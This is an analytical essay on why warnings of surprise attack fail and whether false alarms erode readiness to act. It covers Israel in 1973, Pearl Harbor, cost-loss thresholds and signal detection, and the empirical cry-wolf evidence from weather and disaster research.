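# False Alarms, Costly Mobilization and Failures to Act on Warning, from Surprise Attacks to AI

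## How a warning becomes action, and where it can fail

States have often suffered surprise attacks despite warnings, and Israel in 1973 is among the most studied cases. That spring, Israel's commanders thought an Arab attack fairly likely and the country mobilized at great expense, but no war came. In October, signs of an attack reappeared. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) reports that Israel kept most of its soldiers in the reserves and counted on 48 hours' notice to call them up. Yet the call-up began only on the morning of 6 October, and Egyptian and Syrian forces crossed the ceasefire lines at 2 p.m., according to the scholar Ofer Israeli. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) relays one explanation, that the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, had lost credibility by being wrong in May and could no longer sway his colleagues when he was right. This would be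 an example of the cry-wolf effect, in which earlier false alarms make people less ready to act on a warning. Judging whether this explanation is right requires knowing what must happen between the first sign of an attack and a soldier reaching his position.

A warning is a message that a specific danger may be coming, passed to someone able to act on it. Practitioners do not all agree on this definition. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, reviewed the literature and consulted experts for the US National Intelligence University, and found people using the basic terms in contradictory ways. He settled on three meanings of the word: a mission, a communication and a mindset. The puzzle of 1973 concerns warning as communication.

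Governments want warnings because permanent readiness costs too much. With timely notice, a country can leave its reservists at their jobs until it needs them. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025), a study for the Israeli army, quotes Ehud Barak, a former head of military intelligence, who in 1985 called early warning "the Archimedean lever of the entire concept" of Israeli security. But a country that saves money this way has little other protection if the warning does not get through.

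### From the first sign to the response

Scholars divide the process into different steps. Copple uses the strategist Thomas Mahnken's four-link chain: intelligence agencies observe or miss what the enemy does, analysts interpret it well or badly, decision-makers act or do not, and the action they choose is right or wrong. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, also has four steps. Burkett (2017), who reviewed Dahl's book for the CIA's journal, lists them as collection, analysis, dissemination and policymakers' willingness to accept what they hear. Merging the two schemes gives six steps: collection, analysis, communication, belief, decision and response.

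Collection fails when no one observes the enemy's preparations, often because the enemy has hidden them. The Japanese carriers sailing for Hawaii in 1941 kept radio silence while stations ashore sent false radio traffic to conceal their absence.

Analysis can fail even when information is plentiful. *Beyond the Binary* (Nikki Ikani, 2025) gives an example from outside war. British planners expected a pandemic, and a 2018 government risk assessment rated the impact of pandemic influenza at five out of five and that of newly identified infectious diseases at three. When COVID-19 arrived, the country had prepared for flu, which spreads differently.

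A warning can fail at the communication stage. In 2015 Dutch intelligence told the US National Security Agency that Russian hackers were inside the network of the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the Democratic Party. The warning reached an FBI agent that summer. According to Ikani, the agent telephoned the committee's switchboard in September and was put through to a general help desk. An employee who took a later call wrote a mild memo about it, partly because the employee doubted that the caller was from the FBI. Full cooperation began in June 2016, nine months after the first call, and WikiLeaks published the stolen emails in July.

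The people who receive a warning then have to believe it. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American agencies gave their allies detailed warnings of the attack, but the French and German governments remained unconvinced, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. Ikani attributes much of their disbelief to the earlier American intelligence failure over Iraq.

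Officials who believe a warning must still decide what to do about it. After the CIA briefed the White House on the Russian operation in August 2016, officials "debated courses of action without truly taking one", according to a Senate committee quoted by Ikani. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces a passage in which the economist describes the underlying habit: people cannot rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late.

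A warning can come too late because responding takes time. Reservists have to travel, and aircraft have to disperse. James Wirtz, an intelligence scholar who studied the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam, argued that every warning has a critical point after which it yields diminishing returns, however clear it is and whoever receives it. The Israeli order of 6 October came well past that point.

A long chain can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. If each of the six steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). Real failures are not independent, and Ikani stresses that they can reinforce one another, because muddled reporting makes leaders less receptive and leaders' priorities influence what analysts look for.

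### Failing to see and failing to act

People use "intelligence failure" to mean either that nobody saw the danger or that the people in charge received and understood the warning but did not act in time. The second is a response failure, which better spying will not fix.

In *Strategic Warning*, written for the CIA's center for the study of analysis, Jack Davis (2003) classifies the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a response failure. On his reading of the public record, intelligence agencies gave a general warning of a major al-Qaeda attack, and officials received and believed it, but the government did not take protective measures to match. The finding calls for some caution because it is a CIA publication judging the CIA's own warnings adequate. Ikani is more critical of the officials, who had made missile defense the center of their security policy, so that warnings about terrorists made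 little impression on them. Davis himself reports a similar view, that leaders believed the warning at one level without committing to it.

Davis also lists reasons officials hesitate to act on a specific warning. They have other demands on their attention, they worry about spending heavily on defenses that may prove unnecessary, and they remember earlier warnings that came to nothing. The last reason is the cry-wolf effect, though Davis does not use that term, and he offers it as an insider's observation without testing it.

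The sources disagree about which step failed in October 1973. Copple attributes the failure to collection and analysis, since Israeli intelligence was watching Egypt's air force for signs of a bombing campaign while Egypt planned to start with a ground crossing of the Suez Canal. Ikani, following the strategist Michael Handel, says that decision-makers received a warning but balked at the cost of mobilization and the risk of provoking the enemy. The difference matters because an earlier false alarm can easily make a leader doubt a new warning or resist paying for mobilization, but it is much harder to see how a false alarm in May would cause an analyst to watch the wrong part of the Egyptian military in October.

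### Kinds of warning and kinds of error

Strategic warning is notice that an attack is becoming likely. Tactical warning is notice that it is about to happen or has begun, ideally including where and by whom. Copple traces the progression from one to the other in Ukraine. American and British services warned of an attack three months ahead. Russian forces then massed near the border, which she classes as an intermediate, "ambiguous" stage of warning. Tactical warning came on 19 February 2022, days before the first bombardment, when the Russians set up field hospitals there.

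The boundaries are less clear in advance. Copple describes a US military planning session at which officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what would count as unambiguous warning of war and ended further apart than they began. She concludes that military plans should not depend on getting such a warning. Proctor would go further and retire the words "strategic" and "tactical" because they cause misunderstanding. The terms are still useful, because the two kinds of warning support different precautions. In Davis's comparison with a householder, strategic warning can justify buying better locks, but only tactical warning gives reason to expect a burglar tonight. Davis also cites scholars who argue that a well-prepared government with no warning of a particular attack will limit the damage better than an unprepared government that has been warned.

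An indicator is an observable event, chosen in advance, that analysts expect to see more often when an enemy is preparing an attack. Setting up a field hospital is one example, since few armies do so without expecting casualties. A troop movement toward a border is weak evidence by itself because troops also move there for exercises. Evidence that points to the real danger is called a signal, and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it, including whatever the enemy has planted, is called noise.

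Whether or not anyone warns, the attack may or may not come, which gives four outcomes.

| | Attack comes | No attack comes |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning given** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning given** | Miss | Correct silence |

A false alarm isn't always a mistake. An analyst who correctly puts the chance of attack at one in ten, and warns every time, will on average raise nine false alarms for every real attack. A good record is not proof of good judgment either. Betts repeats the story of a British Foreign Office man who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. He boasted, "I was only wrong twice," referring to the two world wars.

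The table can also be misleading. It counts a response failure as a hit, since the warning was correct, even if the defenders did nothing with it. If the enemy calls off an attack because the defender is alert, the table counts the warning as a false alarm. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's point that the agency's success would then make its own prediction false and so discredit it.

### Is surprise inevitable?

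Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) shaped the modern debate about failures of warning. American agencies held much of the relevant information in 1941, but no one at the center put it together. Some of it was lost among signals pointing to a Japanese move south or into Siberia, bureaucracy slowed some, and secrecy kept some from the people who needed it. On this view, the hard part is picking out the relevant signals before an attack, because they become obvious only afterwards.

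Betts argued that some intelligence failures are unavoidable because evidence is ambiguous, cautious analysts hedge, and reforms decay once the scandal that prompted them has faded. Above all, he argued, the worst mistakes are usually made by the leaders who use intelligence, and no reorganization can remove their preconceptions. He is most persuasive on the standard remedies. As E-International Relations summarizes his argument, assuming the worst about every threat is expensive and makes people less sensitive to the real ones. Colleagues soon discount an official devil's advocate, appointed to argue against the consensus, because dissent is his job. Betts thought reform could lower the rate of error but never to zero. His 1982 book *Surprise Attack* extended the subject to defense planning.

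Handel reached a similar conclusion in 1977 from the Israeli case, that a state can dampen the effects of a surprise attack but cannot guarantee against one. In Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7 and the Theory of Surprise*, Wirtz quotes one of Handel's paradoxes: "The greater the risk, the less likely it seems". A strong defender finds a weak attacker's gamble absurd and dismisses warnings of it, so the attack meets no resistance. Wirtz sees the same pattern in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli officers reportedly had the plan at least a year in advance but thought it beyond Hamas's abilities.

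Azar Gat's *Strategic Surprise* (2024) makes the strongest claim, that every attempt at surprise in the twentieth century succeeded. But this count covers only attempts, so it may omit attackers who saw the other side mobilize and decided not to attack. It therefore cannot show that warning is futile.

Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), tried to repair this bias by comparing failures with successes. He found that success depended on precise, tactical-level intelligence and leaders willing to listen, more than on imagination and clever analysis. He thinks Wohlstetter misread her own case, and that in 1941 the United States had collected too few specific signals rather than losing them in noise. His book lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012. The list is a useful corrective to a literature built on disasters, but it does not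 by itself prove that warnings stopped the plots, because some plots fail through the plotters' own incompetence.

Burkett's main objection is that when policymakers reject a warning, Dahl blames the intelligence service for not being clear or specific enough. Dahl replies that the surprise does just as much harm whoever was right beforehand. That is true, but his argument may still be circular. If receptive leaders are simply those who acted, then "warnings work when leaders are receptive" means little more than that warnings work when leaders act on them. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly adds that Dahl lumped military and terrorism cases together without examining who receives the warning and what they do with it. Military commanders routinely deploy forces on uncertain information, but this does not describe his terrorism cases.

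The Israeli historian Uri Bar-Joseph also disputes that warning failures are inevitable. In *The Historian Who Says Israel Didn't Screw Up the Yom Kippur War*, he told Aderet (2023) that the failure was the fault of one man, military intelligence chief Eli Zeira, rather than the whole system. According to The Wilson Quarterly's (2014) summary of his research, Zeira did not use a secret set of "special means" for collecting intelligence. With someone else in the post, the warning might have come in time. Others spread the blame more widely, and Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (2022) says Israelis still debate whether intelligence officers or politicians were at fault.

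These positions conflict less than they seem to. Betts argues that some surprises will always get through, and Bar-Joseph could accept that while still arguing that the one in October 1973 need not have. Shapira reports that Betts later distinguished factual, technical warnings, where the main difficulty is collection, from warnings about political choices still open, where the main difficulty is analysis. Dahl's remedy seems best suited to the factual kind, because a hidden plot has a place and a date that someone can discover. By contrast, a president may not yet know himself whether he will go to war.

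### Success and failure by degrees

Ikani argues against calling a whole episode a warning failure, because the label doesn't show reformers what to fix and invites them to punish the wrong people. She instead grades each episode separately on analysis, process (whether the message reached the right people in time) and politics (whether those people were open to it). The five possible grades are full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, and complete failure. She grades her three cases as follows.

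| Case | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the US election of 2016 | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success or failure |
| Warnings in the European Union before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success or failure | Near success | Significant failure |

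The grades are her own judgments, based on 23 public records and other published accounts. She picked the cases to illustrate the scheme, so they do not test it, but they do show how little the single word "failure" would explain. The American agencies identified the Russian hackers correctly and early, so reforming their analysis would not have fixed the problem at the help desk.

Ikani's scheme has a gap that matters for the Israeli puzzle. It awards full political success when leaders accept a warning, consider acting on it and have enough time to do so, even if they then do nothing. She counts the American warning about Ukraine as a success although the invasion went ahead, which is fair, since the agencies had done their job. But by the same standard, a cabinet that believed a warning, discussed it in good time and then declined to pay for a mobilization could also count as a full political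 success.

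## When acting on an uncertain warning is worth the cost

A cabinet that believes a warning may still be right not to mobilize. Mobilizing costs money whether or not the enemy attacks, and sometimes an attack is too unlikely to justify the expense. Meteorologists have long used a simple rule for such decisions, and it works for armies too.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L if the danger came. A government that takes the precaution pays C in every case. A government that does without it pays nothing if the danger stays away and L if it comes. If the probability of danger is p, going without costs pL on average, so the precaution is the cheaper choice when

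p > C/L.

Acting on a warning is worthwhile when the probability of the event exceeds C/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. If calling up the reserves costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 percent. A government that mobilized at every 2 percent chance of attack would do so needlessly 49 times out of 50 and would still break even. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson likewise advise users of weather forecasts to act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10 percent if protection costs a tenth of the loss.

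The formula is sometimes written differently. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a study of how security teams should sort alerts about possible cyberattacks, sets the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the cost of a miss at 10, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 10), about 9 percent. The two versions are equivalent. The study assigns no cost to responding to a real attack, so its 10 is how much more a miss costs than a hit, which is L − C in the cost-loss version.

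Copple thinks military planners should stop expecting an unambiguous warning. Waiting for one sets the rule's threshold for acting at 100 percent, which makes sense only if the precaution would cost as much as the attack.

Estimating C and L is the hard part. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) attempts it for Pearl Harbor. The paper models a US Navy analyst who, from 27 November 1941, updates her estimate of the Japanese carriers' location every twelve hours, with their radio silence as her only new evidence. She initially gives Manila Bay an 85.5 percent chance of being the target and Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, 9.5 percent. The model still recommends an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the chance of an attack there within days was too small to show on the paper's graph.

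Blum and Paté-Cornell's assumptions about cost explain this. They supposed that an attack on Oahu without warning would do 100,000 times as much harm as an alert would cost, so the simple rule gives a threshold of 0.001 percent. They admit that no document supports these figures and that the recommendation depends strongly on them. A ratio that extreme would justify an alert on nearly any day when an attack was conceivable. In the model, however, the analyst does better to wait for more evidence until 2 December, for two reasons. The model discounts future costs by 1.5 percent a day, which slightly lowers the cost of an alert the longer the analyst waits. It also assumes that two days' notice is enough, so an earlier alert brings no extra benefit.

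### What an imperfect alarm is worth

Most governments have an intelligence service that raises the alarm or stays silent, sometimes wrongly, rather than a ready estimate of the probability of attack. Suppose the chance of attack in any given period is 5 percent, and the service raises the alarm before 80 percent of attacks (its hit rate) and in 10 percent of quiet periods (its false-alarm rate). Over 1,000 periods, it would raise the alarm before 40 of the 50 attacks and in 95 of the 950 quiet periods. The probability of attack given an alarm is therefore 40 out of 135 (40 + 95), or about 30 percent.

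About 70 percent of the alarms are false, but the government should still act on every one, because the 30 percent chance that an alarm is real is far above its 2 percent threshold for acting.

The service's silences are worth even more than its alarms, because the original 5 percent chance of attack was already above the threshold for mobilizing. A government with no intelligence service should therefore stay mobilized permanently. When the service is silent, the chance of attack falls to 10/865, about 1.2 percent, which is below the threshold, so the reservists can go home. A formula from CAWCR, an Australian center for weather and climate research, totals the expense by counting C for each hit or false alarm and L for each miss. Over the 1,000 periods, never mobilizing costs 2,500 units and always mobilizing costs 1,000. Mobilizing only on an alarm costs 635, of which 500 comes from the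 ten attacks the service missed.

A warning service can be good at its job and still produce a high share of false alarms. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, gives the example of a company that tests 1,000 employees for drugs. The test catches 95 percent of users and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the others, which is better than most medical diagnosis. But if only 2 percent of employees use drugs, the test flags 68 people, of whom only 19 are users. When the danger is rare, even an excellent detector has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch a real threat.

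This is also why the builders and users of a detector can disagree about how well it works. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares describes systems for finding bombs and screening cargo that do well in testing but sound so many false alarms in use that operators ignore them or switch them off. "False-alarm rate" here always means the share of quiet periods with an alarm, which is 10 percent in the worked example. Elsewhere it can mean the share of alarms that are false, which is 70 percent in the same example.

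### Trading misses for false alarms

An analyst's evidence varies in strength, and someone has to decide how much is enough to raise an alarm. Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime work on radar, separates that choice from the analyst's skill, meaning the ability to tell an attack from a quiet period. One common measure of skill, d′, is the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after both are converted to z-scores. If skill stays the same, requiring less evidence produces more hits but also more false alarms. Getting more hits without more false alarms requires better sources or better analysis.

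In the table, the service from the worked example has roughly constant skill (d′ of about 2.1), and only the amount of evidence it demands varies.

| Evidence demanded | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 1,000 periods | Misses | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 52% | 2% | 19 | 24 | 58% | 1,245 |
| Moderate | 80% | 10% | 95 | 10 | 30% | 635 |
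| Weak | 94% | 28% | 266 | 3 | 15% | 463 |

The service with the highest share of real alarms is the worst value of the three. Most of its alarms are real, but it misses nearly half the attacks, and the government would save money by ignoring it and staying mobilized all year. The cheapest service is wrong in 85 percent of its alarms. The order could reverse if mobilization cost more or an attack caused a smaller loss, so the share of false alarms alone doesn't show whether a service warns too readily.

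In practice, military and intelligence services seem to adjust to their most recent mistake. McClelland points to two American warships in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of the USS *Stark* tracked an Iraqi jet, did not treat it as hostile, and lost 37 sailors to its missiles. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. He suggests that the first error made commanders quicker to see a threat, and he reads the mistaken claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a similar reaction to missing the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both explanations are plausible, but each is inferred from a pair of events rather than measured. Laboratory experiments do show that people shift their thresholds when the penalties for errors change.

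### How far a false alarm should lower trust

A false alarm is a reason to trust its source a little less, since unreliable sources raise more of them. The loss of trust should be smaller when a reliable source would often make the same mistake.

Suppose a government is unsure whether its source is good or worthless. A good source, like the service above, raises an alarm in 10 percent of quiet periods and before 80 percent of attacks. A worthless source raises an alarm in 30 percent of periods, whether or not an attack is coming. Because a worthless source is three times as likely to raise an alarm in a quiet period, each false alarm divides the odds that the source is good by three, by Bayes' rule. After one false alarm, a government that began at even odds should put the chance that its source is good at 25 percent.

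A source's silence is also evidence of whether it is good. The good source is silent in 90 percent of quiet periods and the worthless one in 70 percent, so each correct silence multiplies the odds that the source is good by 9/7. Four correct silences multiply those odds by about 2.7 and bring the government's estimate that the source is good back to 48 percent, nearly where it started.

An audience that forgets when its sources were correctly silent will end up distrusting all of them. In ten quiet periods, a good source will on average raise one false alarm and stay silent nine times. That record should more than triple the odds that the source is good. If the audience counts only the alarm, the odds fall by two thirds, and after three such alarms it will put the chance that the source is good below 4 percent. McClelland thinks intelligence agencies face such an audience, since nobody praises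 them for the many countries they correctly said had no forbidden weapons.

*Socio-meteorology* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2021) simulates such an audience. In its model of flood warnings, the public's trust rises after a correct warning and falls after a miss or a false alarm, but a correct silence leaves it unchanged. In one run, repeated false alarms over a decade lowered trust so much that a severe flood twelve years later did extra damage, even though the warning of it was accurate. False alarms therefore carry what Sawada and colleagues call an "implicit cost" even when responding to them is free. The choice of warning threshold matters more where floods are rare, because forecasters get few chances to regain trust, and surprise attacks are much rarer than floods. Sawada and colleagues concede that data do not fully support their trust equation, and experiments and surveys give mixed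 results on whether real people react this way.

Even a government that calculates the odds correctly may respond differently to a second alarm. Suppose mobilization is more expensive, so that the threshold is 10 percent, and the chance of attack in any period is still 5 percent. If the source is as likely to be reliable as not, an alarm raises the chance of attack to about 13 percent, and the government should mobilize. If nothing happens, the next alarm raises it to only about 8 percent, and the government should not mobilize. With a threshold of 2 percent, it should mobilize both times. So if Elazar's colleagues did trust him less in October 1973 because of the May alarm, that alone would not show they were unreasonable. It would depend on how much they discounted his warning and how close the decision was to their threshold.

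### Ninety-nine false alarms

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about risks from AI, applies the cost-loss rule to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. If the wolf would do a hundred times as much harm as a wasted trip up the hill, it is worth accepting as many as 99 false alarms to stop one attack. She notes that the boy was lying, whereas people now use "crying wolf" for any honest alarm that came to nothing. She worries that people who see a real but unlikely danger keep quiet because they think they get only one chance to warn.

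In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy shouts that there is a 5 percent chance of a wolf. The villagers find none and mistakenly conclude that his probabilities are wrong.

The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out several things, starting with who bears the burden of a false alarm. One reader of Grace's essay objected that the shepherd's ratio might be 1 to 100 while his neighbors' is 1 to 10. The shepherd should then shout at a 1 percent chance of a wolf, but the neighbors should get out of bed only at 10 percent. If they cannot tell his 1 percent shouts from his 50 percent shouts, they may reasonably ignore them all.

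*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models a version of this conflict as a game between an authority that can order an evacuation and a person who can obey or stay. The problem arises when the authority wants people to leave even after its detector gives a reassuring reading, while the evacuee would leave only if the detector had signaled a threat. The authority then gives some orders on weak evidence, and the evacuee, knowing this, obeys only some of the time. Better detection can solve the problem, because the authority then has enough confidence in a reassuring reading not to order an evacuation. Making orders more costly to give can also solve it, because people know that the authority wouldn't give a costly order lightly, but Rigos and colleagues call that wasteful.

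Intelligence services seem vulnerable to the same problem, because they do not pay for the mobilizations they prompt but take much of the blame for a missed threat. McClelland says American terrorism analysts have learned that avoiding blame for a miss matters much more than avoiding false alarms.

Grace's calculation also assumes that the hundredth precaution costs as much as the first. That may be about right for a villager with a free hour. An army that mobilizes repeatedly drains its budget, wears out equipment, loses training time and tries its reservists' patience. If the fifth call-up costs three times as much as the first, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 2 percent to 6 percent. The state must also be able to pay for all the false alarms that come before the attack that justifies them, which an average over many years doesn't show.

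Nor do precautions always work. L in the formula is the loss that the precaution would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the attack would do. If mobilizing averts only half the damage, the threshold doubles to 4 percent, and if the order comes too late to avert anything, no probability justifies it. (Some precautions also make the attack more likely, which the simple rule ignores.)

The last difficulty is that nobody can score a vague warning. Grace points out that someone who only ever claims that a disaster is possible can be wrong indefinitely without being caught. She proposes collecting many predictions from each person and scoring them, which requires the predictions to be definite. McClelland searched several years of unclassified National Intelligence Estimates, the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments, and found that they seldom used the graded terms defined on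 their own introductory page, such as "unlikely" and "even chance." They far more often used "could," which no outcome can contradict.

Even numerical probabilities may not help much in judging a forecaster's warnings of rare disasters. A forecaster who correctly gives a 1 percent chance each time will go 99 warnings without a disaster more than a third of the time (0.99⁹⁹ is about 0.37). The chance of such a run falls to one in twenty only after about 300 warnings. No one gives 300 warnings of war, so forecasters would have to be scored on smaller, more frequent predictions, such as whether a given unit will move this month, and skill at those may not carry over to predicting war.

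### When users tolerate few false alarms

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assign dollar values to the fable. Responding to a shout takes six villagers an hour each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The cost-loss ratio is therefore 10 percent, so the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is at least that high, and as many as 90 percent of his shouts could be false. The villagers in the story stopped responding when only about two thirds of his shouts had been false.

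The paper then lets people's compliance depend on the warning threshold, t. Its simplest version assumes that every forecast probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally common and that the share of people who obey equals the threshold, so if forecasters warn only above 60 percent, 60 percent of people respond. Warnings then cover a share 1 − t² of harmful events, and people heed a share t of those warnings. If responding costs almost nothing, the best threshold maximizes t(1 − t²), which happens at 1/√3, or about 58 percent. Warnings at that threshold avert 38 percent of the harm, compared with 10 percent at a threshold of 10 percent, where only a tenth of people respond. Britain's Met Office was using a threshold of 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather.

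This result depends heavily on its assumptions, so it should not be read as general advice to keep quiet about unlikely attacks. If users are less impatient with false alarms, the best threshold falls to about 30 percent in one case, where a precaution costs a hundredth of the loss. That is still thirty times the cost-loss ratio, and using it cuts the average cost by more than half. When confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5 percent. Surprise attacks look much more like this case, since an intelligence service may never put the probability at 58 percent before the attack begins. Roulston and Smith add that the true relation between false alarms and compliance is "poorly understood."

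One recommendation is that forecasters give probabilities and leave the decision to the people who bear the consequences. A forecaster who says only "storm" or "no storm" has guessed the users' cost-loss ratios and their tolerance for false alarms, usually without saying so. Given an estimate of 10 percent, a cabinet whose threshold is 2 percent could properly mobilize, while an ally whose threshold is 20 percent could properly decline to.

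## The cry-wolf effect and the evidence for it

The cry-wolf effect is a fall in people's readiness to act on a warning, caused by earlier false alarms. It is hard to prove because nobody can observe how the same people would have responded to the same warning without those false alarms. Researchers instead compare people who have experienced many false alarms with people who have experienced few.

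Some loss of trust after a false alarm is reasonable, so a fall in readiness is not necessarily a mistake. Most researchers have measured whether readiness fell but have not asked how far it should have fallen.

People may also stop responding to warnings for reasons other than false alarms. They can tire of alarms that were all true, or they can run out of money. A family that spent its savings on the last evacuation may believe the next warning completely and still stay at home, whether or not the last alarm was true. FREE Network's *Saving Lives During War* (2025) describes a survey experiment with 2,006 Ukrainians during the Russian invasion of 2022. Respondents thought an evacuation message much more effective if it included a clear plan for leaving, while changes in how it framed the danger made little difference. They already knew about the danger, so a better record of true alarms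 would have helped them little.

A reader of Grace's essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* pointed out that the boy's lies discredit him but not the idea of a wolf attack. The villagers can still listen to another shepherd. An honest false alarm can cast doubt on other shepherds too, because any of them might have made the same mistake when looking at the same hill. The fable is a poor guide to failed warnings of war because most of those are sincere.

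### Cancelled threats and salted roads

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described laboratory experiments on the problem. He threatened volunteers with something unpleasant, called it off, and then threatened them again. The second threat frightened them less, and he called this loss of credibility the false-alarm effect. He started with a simple threat and then added other factors: the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat, the chance to take protective action, and time pressure. He also tried to restore credibility by explaining why the alarm had been false.

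False alarms can make people slower to act without making them less afraid, however. In Carnation, Washington, a town below a dam, the warning siren has sounded falsely eight times in four years. "I just don't trust it anymore," one resident told Nautilus. She said she would still feel a rush of panic if it went off, but would wait to find out whether the alarm was real before acting.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, measured decisions rather than fear. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. The analysis covered 354 students, each playing the manager of a road-maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of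 freezing was at least 20 percent. A computer aid advised most of the students each night, and LeClerc varied how readily it recommended salting.

| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salt | Nights it advised salt | Share of that advice that was false | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
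| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students agreed with the aid no more often than a control group that never saw its advice. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer. Compliance rose too, until the aid started missing most of the freezing nights. Compliance then fell back to 1, its lowest level, even though students reported the most trust in that aid.

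Roulston and Smith's model, described above, implies that forecasters should warn less often so that people will listen. LeClerc tested this by comparing students whose decision aid advised salting roads at a 20 percent chance of frost with students whose aid did so only at 30 percent, and found no significant difference in trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Telling students the probability of frost helped more, cutting the expected cost of their decisions from $1,052 to $1,002 a night across all the groups that had an aid.

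These mixed results may explain why people cite the experiment for opposite conclusions. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn claim to have the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, and they call the effect moderate. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, list the same paper among those that suggest no effect. Both descriptions are defensible, because the aid that raised the most false alarms did worse on most measures, but a realistic reduction in false alarms made very little difference. The experiment also covered a narrow range of false-alarm rates. Even the most cautious aid was wrong more than half the time, so the results cannot show how people treat a source that is usually right.

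LeClerc found that stating a low probability can discourage people from taking a worthwhile precaution. In earlier versions of the task, salting was worthwhile from about a 17 percent chance of frost. When the chance was between 17 and 23 percent, students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw only a forecast temperature. Stating the odds could have the same effect on warnings of surprise attack, which usually come with low probabilities.

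### Storms and floods

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared more than 20,000 tornadoes that struck the continental United States between 1986 and 2004. It found that tornadoes did more harm in places with a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths, after controlling for the tornado's strength, the length of the warning and other factors.

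The effect is large, but the data contain no record of anyone ignoring a warning. Tornadoes may be harder to survive in places where they are hard to forecast, for reasons the statistics did not capture.

Surveys can measure whether people notice false alarms and whether those who do trust warnings less. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025) review two such surveys in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*. Ripberger and colleagues found that Americans in areas with more false alarms noticed them, that those who noticed them trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less willing to respond in future. Trainor and colleagues found that people took fewer protective actions where the false-alarm ratio was higher, even though they did not perceive it as higher. The cry-wolf theory doesn't easily explain this second result, because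 it is unclear how false alarms could have made residents distrustful if they hadn't noticed them.

Lim and colleagues found no such effect. They surveyed about 4,100 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and matched the answers to county records. On average, people thought that 39 percent of tornado warnings in their area were false. The actual figure for their counties was about 87 percent, and people's estimates did not correlate with the actual ratios. A county's actual ratio also did not predict whether its residents had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Fifty-eight percent agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, and 38 percent agreed that it would make them more likely to second-guess the next warning. The feelings that increased most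 after a false alarm were relief and gratitude.

People's reports of their own behavior are not very reliable, and the counties differed less than would be ideal for a comparison. Still, about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. If false alarms reliably produced complacency, it should have been easiest to see there.

Evacuating for a hurricane costs far more than sheltering from a tornado, so we might expect false alarms to do more damage there. In 1996 Hurricanes Bertha and Fran both threatened South Carolina and then came ashore in North Carolina. The geographer Dow (1998) presented a study of repeated evacuation orders, done with Susan Cutter. In LeClerc's summary, residents' decisions reflected their own attitude to risk more than intolerance of false alarms, because they felt that official orders took no account of their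 situation. He also cites an analysis by Baker which suggests that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again. But other field researchers have reported that residents give past false alarms as a reason for staying.

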